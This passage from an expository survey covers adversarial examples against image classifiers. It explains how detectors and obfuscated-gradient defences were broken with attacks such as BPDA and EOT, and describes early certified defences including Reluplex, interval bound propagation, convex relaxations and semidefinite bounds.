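The table gives results on MNIST. The middle column shows how often each method stopped an attacker who did not know about it, and the last column shows the average $L_2$ change that an attacker with full knowledge needed to succeed.

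| Method | Stopped, attacker unaware | $L_2$ change, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detecting network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | Effective, no rate given | 3.81 |
| Dropout randomness | 75% | 3.68 |
| Blurring | 80% | 2.05 |

The two second-network methods look excellent in the middle column but nearly useless in the last. They also did little to stop the limited-knowledge attacker. With the extra class, 98 per cent of the examples still transferred, with an average change of 5.3 compared with 5.1 for undefended networks. Blurring did nothing against an attacker who knew about it, because the attacker could differentiate through the averaging of pixels as through any other layer.

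### Detectors that worked only on MNIST

The method that looks for unusual amounts of the last principal components separates adversarial MNIST digits from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' borders, which are almost always pure black. The last components consist mostly of border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack brightens some of those pixels slightly, and the method detects the change. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the last components. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders, the method found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images.

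Restricting a fully connected network's input to the first 25 components made the network nearly three times as hard to fool. But an undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner applied the same restriction to a convolutional network and found no extra robustness.

Kernel density estimation forced attackers to change MNIST images more than any other method did, by an average of 3.81, which is enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it was useless. For 80 per cent of the test images, the nearest adversarial example had a higher likelihood than the original, so a detector that rejects unlikely images would have accepted the adversarial example whenever it accepted the original.

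### Dropout and the value of randomness

The dropout detector runs each image through the network about 30 times. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities in one run, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \text{average of } \|F_r(x)\|^2 \ - \ \|\text{average of } F_r(x)\|^2$$

With two classes and two runs that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the uncertainty is $0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$. If the runs agree exactly, it is zero. The detector rejects any input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold of about 0.02.

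Carlini and Wagner first put $U$ into the merged network in place of the detector's score, and the attack failed, with the detector still catching 60 per cent of the examples. Many evaluations would have stopped there and reported a robust defence. They instead looked for the cause and found that $U$ depends on probabilities rather than logits, so it changes by orders of magnitude and no constant suits it. Their second attack ignored $U$ altogether. They fixed $K$ random choices of which units to switch off, which gave $K$ ordinary networks, and looked for one image that fools them all:

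$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If every sampled network gives an image the same wrong answer, the next random one probably will too, so the image's uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The average change was 3.68 on MNIST, which the paper calls the largest for any of the ten detectors, although it also reports 3.81 for kernel density. On CIFAR-10, dropout did force the largest change, about 1.1, which the paper estimates is five times the change needed to fool an undefended network, but people still could not see it.

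Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for future work. They reasoned that an attacker who can't predict the random choices must make examples that transfer between networks, which takes larger changes to the input.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

By early 2018, researchers routinely tested their new defences against strong many-step attacks, and several defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of these defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker. This problem, known as gradient masking, was already familiar from defensive distillation and one-step adversarial training. The paper used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design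 necessarily masks the gradient, excluding networks that learn to mask it during training, and distinguished three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors wanted to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code is the same for 0.69, but it gains a seventh 1 just above 0.7. The encoding's slope is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

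Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices for every input. The attacker can compute a gradient for one set of choices, but the defence will make different ones next time. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off units in every layer of a trained network.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop before classifying the image, with each step feeding the next. The gradient through the loop is a product of one factor per step. Over 200 steps, factors of 0.9 shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, while factors of 1.1 increase it about 190-million-fold. Defense-GAN has a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and uses such a loop to search for the generated image closest to the input. The classifier then receives only the generated image, which is supposed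 to omit the attacker's changes.

### Rounding pixels, and a stand-in for the backward pass

Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues used a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Many defences first clean up the image with some function $g$ and then give the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. If $g$ has no useful slope, the attacker can't work backwards through it. But a clean-up step should leave natural images nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the function that leaves everything unchanged has a slope of exactly 1. The attacker therefore runs the real defence forwards and treats $g$ as if it did nothing on the way back:

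$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x) \Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before passing the image to a linear classifier. The classifier has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and gives the correct class a score of 2. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.1. Moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.46 doesn't change the score, since both values round to 0.4. The slope of the score is zero for all 784 pixels, so FGSM returns the original image.

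With BPDA the attack goes like this:

1. Round the image and compute the loss on the rounded version.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each rounded pixel value.
3. Use those slopes for the unrounded pixels, as though rounding were not there.
4. Move the unrounded pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and stay within the budget.

The slopes now have the right signs, and every pixel moves by the full 0.1. A pixel that goes from 0.45 to 0.55 now rounds to 0.6, so the classifier receives a change of 0.2. A pixel that goes from 0.35 to 0.45 still rounds to 0.4, so the classifier receives no change. If the pixel values are spread evenly, half of them cross a rounding threshold, and the score falls by $392 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 3.92$. That is exactly what it would have been without the defence, and the score ends at −1.92. (Rounding does more for handwritten digits, where most pixels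 are far from a threshold.)

For a linear classifier, one step is enough. In a deep network the borrowed gradients are only approximate, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trick for JPEG compression, which also rounds numbers and roughly preserves the picture. Machine-learning researchers already knew this special case as the straight-through estimator.

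If the defence changes the input's form, as thermometer encoding does, the attacker needs a different stand-in. For entry $k$ of a code with $l$ levels, Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l, \ 0), \ 1\big)$$

This has a slope of 1 wherever the real code has a one. Rounding it up gives the real code. (The paper has rounding down, which would turn every entry into zero.)

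An attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. Using it on the forward pass as well means attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that this made the attack many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model.

### Averaging over the defence's random choices

For randomised defences they used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which had come out of the 2017 work on 3D-printed adversarial objects. The attacker can't know which random transformation $t$ the defence will choose, so the attack aims to work on average over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

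$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by drawing several random transformations and averaging the gradients computed under each. Suppose a pixel's slope is 0.5 in 60 per cent of draws and −0.5 in the rest, so that brightening it raises the loss on average. A single draw gives the wrong direction 40 per cent of the time, but the average of 101 draws does so about 2 per cent of the time.

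One of the 2018 defences resized each ImageNet picture from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at random in a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its inventors had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of them, which left the classifier with 32.8 per cent accuracy, and had dismissed anything larger as "computationally impossible". But EOT doesn't need to try every combination. Athalye and colleagues used fresh random draws at each step and reduced the accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the defence gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten.

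The obvious response to EOT is to add more randomness. A 2019 defence, Barrage of Random Transforms, applies several of 25 transformations in a random order, and it resisted EOT in its inventors' tests. Mucsányi and colleagues still rated it among the best defences in 2023. But the attacks in the inventors' tests averaged only 10 or 40 draws per gradient, and even 40 may be too few with that much randomness.

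### Searching where the gradient survives

Athalye and colleagues' third remedy, reparameterisation, avoids the loop in defences like Defense-GAN. If $g$ is the clean-up loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of pixels, and differentiates $f(h(z))$ without going through the loop. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator. An image the generator produced is already the closest generated image to itself, so a perfect search would return it unchanged.

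For every digit they tried, Athalye and colleagues found a nearby generated image that the classifier mislabelled. The average change had an $L_2$ length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no defence. Realistic generated digits can therefore be adversarial examples, which undermines the idea behind Defense-GAN. But the attack failed against the actual defence, because Defense-GAN's search is imprecise and usually settles on a slightly different image, which is often no longer adversarial.

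### The nine defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on defences from papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In a later talk, they counted 13 accepted papers on defences. Nine of these claimed, without proof, that their defence withstood a white-box attacker. The other four included two papers with proofs and Tramèr and colleagues' paper on ensemble adversarial training, which made only black-box claims.

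Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of them completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The table gives the accuracy under attack that each defence's inventors reported and the accuracy left after the new attacks. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 lets each pixel value change by up to about 8 of its 256 levels.

| Defence | Gradients | Data and budget | Claimed | Remaining |
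|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, smallest $L_2$ budget its inventors used | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | No figure | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 51% at half this budget | 0% |
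| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, $L_2$ about 4 | 96% | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The claimed figure for stochastic activation pruning comes from RobustML, a website that records what inventors claim for their defences.

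Most of the attacks used BPDA. It broke thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, and it reduced Defense-GAN to 55 per cent accuracy. Together with EOT, it broke the input transformations, five ways of altering a picture that include rounding its pixel values, compressing it as a JPEG, and rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. Reparameterisation broke none of the nine defences in their original form.

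Some inventors had combined their method with adversarial training and claimed higher accuracy as a result. For thermometer encoding, the claimed accuracy rose from 50 to 80 per cent, but the new attack cut it to 30 per cent, well below what PGD training achieves alone. The inventors had trained the network against a weak attack of their own design, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

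PGD training survived because many-step attacks on it work as they should but still fail on about half the images. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all the symptoms of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed. Cascade adversarial training survived because its inventors had used a strong attack and reported the poor result, whereas PGD training keeps over 70 per cent accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

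According to Athalye and colleagues' talk, most of the papers on the seven broken defences devoted about half their length to evaluation. The inventors had tested against existing attacks, but most had not tried hard to design new ones against their own defence. Athalye and colleagues called for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the finished defence and exploits that knowledge.

They also recommended counting an image as a failure if any of the attacks fools the classifier on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 70 per cent, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to 40. In their view, making each attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nearly all new defences were later tested against adaptive attacks, but researchers who selected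 thirteen of them for re-examination broke them all.

### Replies from the inventors

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the defences' inventors and recorded some of the responses. The inventors of the input transformations pointed out that rebuilding a picture from patches may work better if the attacker doesn't know the exact process. That is true of many defences, but it means depending on the process staying secret.

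Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours grow. The researchers who proposed it for studying adversarial examples said they had never meant it as a defence, but they had argued that it was hard to evade because their own attack on it never succeeded. That attack followed the gradient of the distances to the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues instead made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, without using this gradient. The detector accepted 97 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent of natural images.

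The most substantial reply concerned stochastic activation pruning. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) draw units at random from each layer, with probabilities proportional to the size of their outputs. They switch off the units that are never drawn and scale up the rest to compensate. In a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 draws, a unit with an average output stays on 63 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of that output about 10 per cent of the time. They average many runs to get the final answer.

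*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by one of the defence's inventors and one of its attackers, reported that the 2018 attack had broken an incorrect version of the defence. Carlini had left out the averaging when he rebuilt it. To restore 83 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, he then had to double the number of draws, which left too many units switched on. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

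The defence soon failed. Adversarial examples made on the plain network, without any pruning, fooled the pruned one 70 per cent of the time. This suggested a BPDA attack that used the plain network for the gradient and applied the random pruning only on the forward pass, which cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent. Dhillon and Carlini caution that BPDA doesn't always help, because it uses an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse. They also note that they found the mistake only because both groups had published their code. The 2018 conclusion about pruning was right but rested on faulty evidence, and the same could be true of other attacks that nobody has rechecked.

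### How Defense-GAN fell

*Defense-GAN* (2018) reported adequate protection on two data sets, but noted that the method depended on a well-trained generator and on settings that are hard to tune. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues left Defense-GAN and PGD training as challenges for the audience.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met the first challenge in a revision of July 2019. They searched over the generator's input $z$, as in reparameterisation, and added a little random noise to each generated image to imitate the imprecision of Defense-GAN's own search:

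$$\max_z \ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\text{loss}\left(G(z) + \frac{\sigma \tau}{\|\tau\|_2}, \ y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $\tau$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. Averaging over the noise, which is EOT, favours images that stay adversarial when the search moves them slightly. Accuracy fell from 55 to 3 per cent, or to 5 per cent with the settings that Defense-GAN's inventors recommended.

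The budget of 0.0051 per pixel, multiplied by 784 pixels, allows an $L_2$ length of 4.0. Carlini and Wagner had found that people begin to notice changes in MNIST digits at an average length of 3.81. Defense-GAN is much weaker than the claimed 96 per cent suggests, but these results don't show how it fares against changes too small to see.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues described symptoms that should make anyone suspect masked gradients:

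1. One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

None of these can happen if the attack is working properly. For instance, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat.

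Several papers proposing these defences had reported signs of hidden gradients. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80 per cent accuracy against the white-box attack but 67 per cent against examples made on another network. Dhillon and colleagues reported 76.7 per cent accuracy against a many-step attack on the pruned network and 50.8 per cent against the same attack on the plain one. They explained that the pruned network's gradients are noisy and take a lot of computation, which is correct but is a reason to distrust the higher figure. An unlimited attack fooled the weakest version of Defense-GAN only 30 per cent of the time.

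The signs can also come from a flaw in the attack rather than in the defence. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues had seen FGSM gain almost nothing from a 16-fold larger budget against an undefended network.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, produced a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how strong the noise should be. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with PGD, first in the ordinary way and then with each gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise. These are the accuracies for a budget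 of 4 pixel levels:

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| Noise, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise, one strength per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |

The noise seemed to add between 9 and 13 points of robustness to these two networks, but the better attack showed that it had made them less robust. Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in all 16 noisy networks they trained, including versions of a vision transformer. The networks still kept substantial accuracy under the better attack, presumably because of the adversarial training. The researchers recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but concede that a defence could pass the longer checklist and still hide its gradients.

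RobustBench, a benchmark introduced in 2020, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. These limits rule out the typical sources of all three kinds of obfuscated gradient. By the documentation's own account, they also exclude some defences that do improve robustness, namely those with concrete provable guarantees.

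## 2017 to 2019: the first proofs that no attack can succeed

Researchers turned to proofs partly because so many defences supported only by tests had failed. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, note that later attacks defeated defensive distillation and adversarial training with FGSM, and ask: "Can we somehow end this arms race?" Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, list further failures, including the detectors, and call the situation "untenable" because a single successful attack may be very damaging. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, argue that ending the arms race requires rigorous defences backed by theory.

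Wong and Kolter also mention the broken ICLR 2018 defences, but their paper first appeared in November 2017, so they must have added this in a revision. The ICLR results strengthened an existing motive for seeking proofs of robustness.

Other researchers approached the problem through software verification, the practice of proving that a program can never do certain things. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to check neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Together, 45 small networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. But engineers needed to know that no combination of speeds and angles would produce dangerous advice. They had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a failure in an encounter they had not simulated, just as failed attacks cannot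 rule out an adversarial example.

### One calculation settles the linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the best attack is also the best proof. FGSM finds the worst change exactly in this case, so the budget at which it brings the score $w \cdot x + b$ to zero is both the size of the smallest successful attack and the largest $L_\infty$ radius that anyone can prove safe:

$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

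Here $\|w\|_1$, the $L_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The formula assumes that clipping does not interfere. In the earlier example with 784 weights, $r$ is 0.051. For $L_2$ changes, the Euclidean length of the weights replaces the $L_1$ norm, and the radius in that example is 2/1.4, or about 1.43.

In a deep network the slopes vary from place to place, so the slopes at the original image prove nothing about images nearby. Raghunathan and colleagues instead use the steepest slopes anywhere within the budget. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's. For every permitted image $x'$,

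$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \epsilon \max_{\tilde{x}} \|\nabla m(\tilde{x})\|_1$$

where the maximum covers all images within the budget. Flattening the loss at the original image may defeat FGSM, but it does not improve this guarantee if the slopes are steep further away. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the maximum efficiently for networks in general. Exact methods work through every case that could matter, while conservative methods calculate a simpler limit that may be too pessimistic.

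### Exact verification by splitting into cases

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. The inputs are $x_1 = 1.0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and the hidden units are

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin is $h_1 - h_2$, which starts at $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$.

With a budget of 0.3, $x_1$ can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 and $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.8. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ equals it. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign, which leaves two cases:

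- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the margin is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.4.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$. Both inputs are at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 1.4.

The smallest possible margin is therefore 0.4, and no attack within the budget can succeed.

Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve routinely with the simplex method. But if $n$ units can have either sign, there may be $2^n$ cases, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for such problems.

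Their algorithm, Reluplex, usually avoids most of the cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. To check for an adversarial example, it works as follows:

1. Write down the network, the budget and the condition that the answer is wrong.
2. Look for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some ReLU outputs do not match their inputs.
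3. Correct the mismatched pairs one at a time, and repair any linear constraints that this breaks.
4. If the same pair keeps causing trouble, split the problem into two cases, one with the unit switched on and one with it switched off.
5. Stop when every constraint holds, which gives an adversarial example, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves that there is none.

As it searches, Reluplex also narrows the range of values each variable can take. Once it had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the narrower ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

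The aircraft networks had five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the others solved three. Reluplex also proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another network, it found an input that produced advice inconsistent with the lookup table.

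Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs. At one of them, Reluplex took about ten minutes to prove that no change of up to 0.025 altered the advice, and 24 seconds to find an adversarial example at 0.05. At another, a proof for changes up to 0.01 took six seconds, but one for changes up to 0.1 took about four hours. They used floating-point arithmetic for speed and admit that rounding errors mean the results are not strictly guaranteed.

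Researchers have continued to extend the method, for example to convolutional networks with *Conv-Reluplex*. But as of 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter). Even networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

### Attacks compared with the true minimum

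Exact verification can also find adversarial examples that an attack misses. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network on a handwritten eight with a budget of 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no change that fooled the network, but an exhaustive search found one that made it classify the eight as a two.

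Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured this gap for the Carlini and Wagner attack. They ran Reluplex with different budgets, halving the remaining interval each time, until they knew the smallest successful change to within 0.001. They used ten MNIST digits, with all nine wrong classes as targets for each, and a network with three layers of 24 hidden units that was 97 per cent accurate. They repeated the test on a PGD-trained version of the network. The table gives average $L_\infty$ changes for the cases that Reluplex finished.

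| Network | Cases finished | Carlini and Wagner attack | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| PGD training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On average, the attack came within 12 per cent of the minimum on both networks. In many individual cases, however, the smallest possible change was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had moved away from the best solution at the start and settled in a local minimum, and random restarts did little to help.

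In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, PGD training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the training had made this small network harder to fool for all attacks, existing and future. That was the first proof of this kind for a defence whose inventors had only tested it. But the smallest change shrank in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8 per cent.

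The factor of 4.2 may also be too high for digits in general, because on the ordinary network Reluplex finished mainly the cases where a small change was enough to cause an error. Over all 90 cases, the smallest changes found averaged 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the PGD-trained one, a factor of 3.3, though many of these have not been proven to be the smallest possible.

### Intervals and convex shapes

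A conservative method replaces the search through cases with a quick calculation. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every number in the network, one layer at a time. In the two-input example with a budget of 0.1, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and $x_1 - x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is therefore at least $1.3 - 0.7 = 0.6$. This bound is lower than the true minimum of 0.8 but still positive, so the calculation certifies the input.

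With a budget of 0.3, the limits are 0.9 to 2.1 for the sum and −0.1 to 1.1 for the difference. The lowest margin these intervals allow is $0.9 - 1.1 = -0.2$, so there is no certificate, although the true minimum is 0.4. The interval bound is too low because it combines two values that cannot occur together. The sum is 0.9 only if $x_1$ is 0.7, and the difference is 1.1 only if $x_1$ is 1.3.

For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the calculation uses the midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of the intervals:

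$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, but in an ordinary network the intervals soon become too wide to be useful.

Wong and Kolter keep track of how the numbers depend on one another. If a ReLU's input $\hat{z}$ lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$, they allow its output $z$ to take any value that satisfies

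$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat{z}, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat{z} - \ell)}{u - \ell}$$

On a graph, these conditions form a triangle that contains the bent line of the real ReLU. All constraints are now linear, so the problem doesn't have to be split into cases. In the example with a budget of 0.3, $\ell$ is −0.1 and $u$ is 1.1. The worst point is $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, where the second unit's input is 0.5 and the triangle allows an output of up to 0.55. The margin is then $0.9 - 0.55 = 0.35$, which is enough for a certificate.

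| Method | Lowest margin, budget 0.1 | Lowest margin, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Triangles | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Exact | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The triangles enclose everything the network can output within a larger, convex region (one with no dents). If that region contains no wrong answer, no permitted image can produce one.

Solving this linear problem for every image and every wrong class would be too slow. Wong and Kolter instead used its dual, a related problem in which any valid solution, even one that isn't optimal, gives a guaranteed bound on the original. One backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. They could also compute the bound's gradient with respect to the weights, which let them train a network to improve the bound.

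Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST to resist attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its error rate was 1.80 per cent on unaltered digits and 4.11 per cent under PGD, and they proved that no attack within that limit could raise it above 5.82 per cent. For a network with ordinary training, PGD caused an error rate of 81.68 per cent, and the proof method could not certify any of the digits.

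Training took about five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Accuracy fell more on Fashion-MNIST, a harder task that uses clothing pictures the same size as MNIST digits. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 9.36 to 21.73 per cent, with a guarantee that no attack could raise it above 34.53 per cent.

Wong and Kolter point out that the method can also detect attacks. If an image has a certificate for its predicted class, no change within the budget can have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. A system that rejects every image without a certificate therefore catches all such attacks, whatever the attacker knows. It also rejects some harmless images, but the 5.82 per cent limit implies that these would make up at most that share of MNIST test digits.

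### Training a network for its own certificate

Raghunathan and colleagues returned to bounding the margin by its steepest slopes within the budget, for networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, but they allowed any value in between. If the slopes of the two hidden units in the example are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the margin's slopes are $s_1 - s_2$ for $x_1$ and $s_1 + s_2$ for $x_2$. The absolute values of these add up to at most 2, so a budget of 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 0.6, from 1 to 0.4. In this example, 0.4 is also the true minimum.

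With hundreds of hidden units, finding the worst combination of slopes is itself intractable. Raghunathan and colleagues replace the products of unknown numbers with the entries of a matrix that must meet looser conditions. This gives a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently and whose solution is never lower than the true maximum. The program depends only on the network's weights, so one solution for each pair of classes covers every image.

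They used this limit to train an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. The network misclassified 4.2 per cent of unaltered digits, and they proved that no attack with a budget of 0.1 could make it misclassify more than 35 per cent. PGD made it misclassify about 16 per cent, so the error rate under the strongest possible attack could be anywhere from about 16 to 35 per cent.

Wong and Kolter then trained a network of the same design with their own method, and Raghunathan and colleagues calculated both limits for both networks:

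| Network trained for | Error under PGD | Semidefinite limit | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite limit | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear limit | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each method proved very little about the network trained for the other. The same network had a limit of 99 per cent from one method and a guarantee of 35 per cent from the other, so a limit of 99 per cent does not mean that a network is fragile.

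Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with ordinary software. No general method can verify every program, but people can write programs that can be verified, and training may likewise produce networks that can be verified. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter limit that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it.

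Gowal and colleagues found that, with suitable training, even simple intervals were good enough. Half of their loss was the ordinary loss, and the other half used the worst logits that the intervals allowed, with the correct class at its lower limit and the others at their upper limits. They started with a perturbation budget of zero and raised it slowly, because training was unstable otherwise. The network adapted until its intervals were narrow. They then used an exact solver to calculate the final guarantees, and counted an image as a failure if the solver ran out of time and a simpler method found no proof either.

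On MNIST, no attack could cause an error rate above 2.23 per cent with a budget of 0.1, or above 8.05 per cent with a budget of 0.3. Certified accuracy at the larger budget was therefore about 92 per cent, higher than the 89.3 per cent accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, certified accuracy was 32 per cent with a budget of 8 pixel levels. PGD training had given 45.8 per cent accuracy under a 20-step attack, but that figure was only an upper limit on the PGD-trained network's robustness, so the comparison does not show which network was more robust.

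### Randomised smoothing

None of these methods could certify a full-size ImageNet network. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to do so, with a method that needs to know almost nothing about the network's structure. They borrowed it from differential privacy, which adds random noise to calculations on a database so that the results reveal very little about any one record. A randomised calculation $A$ is differentially private if, for two databases $d$ and $d'$ that differ slightly and any set of results $S$,

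$$P(A(d) \in S) \le e^{a}\, P(A(d') \in S) + b$$

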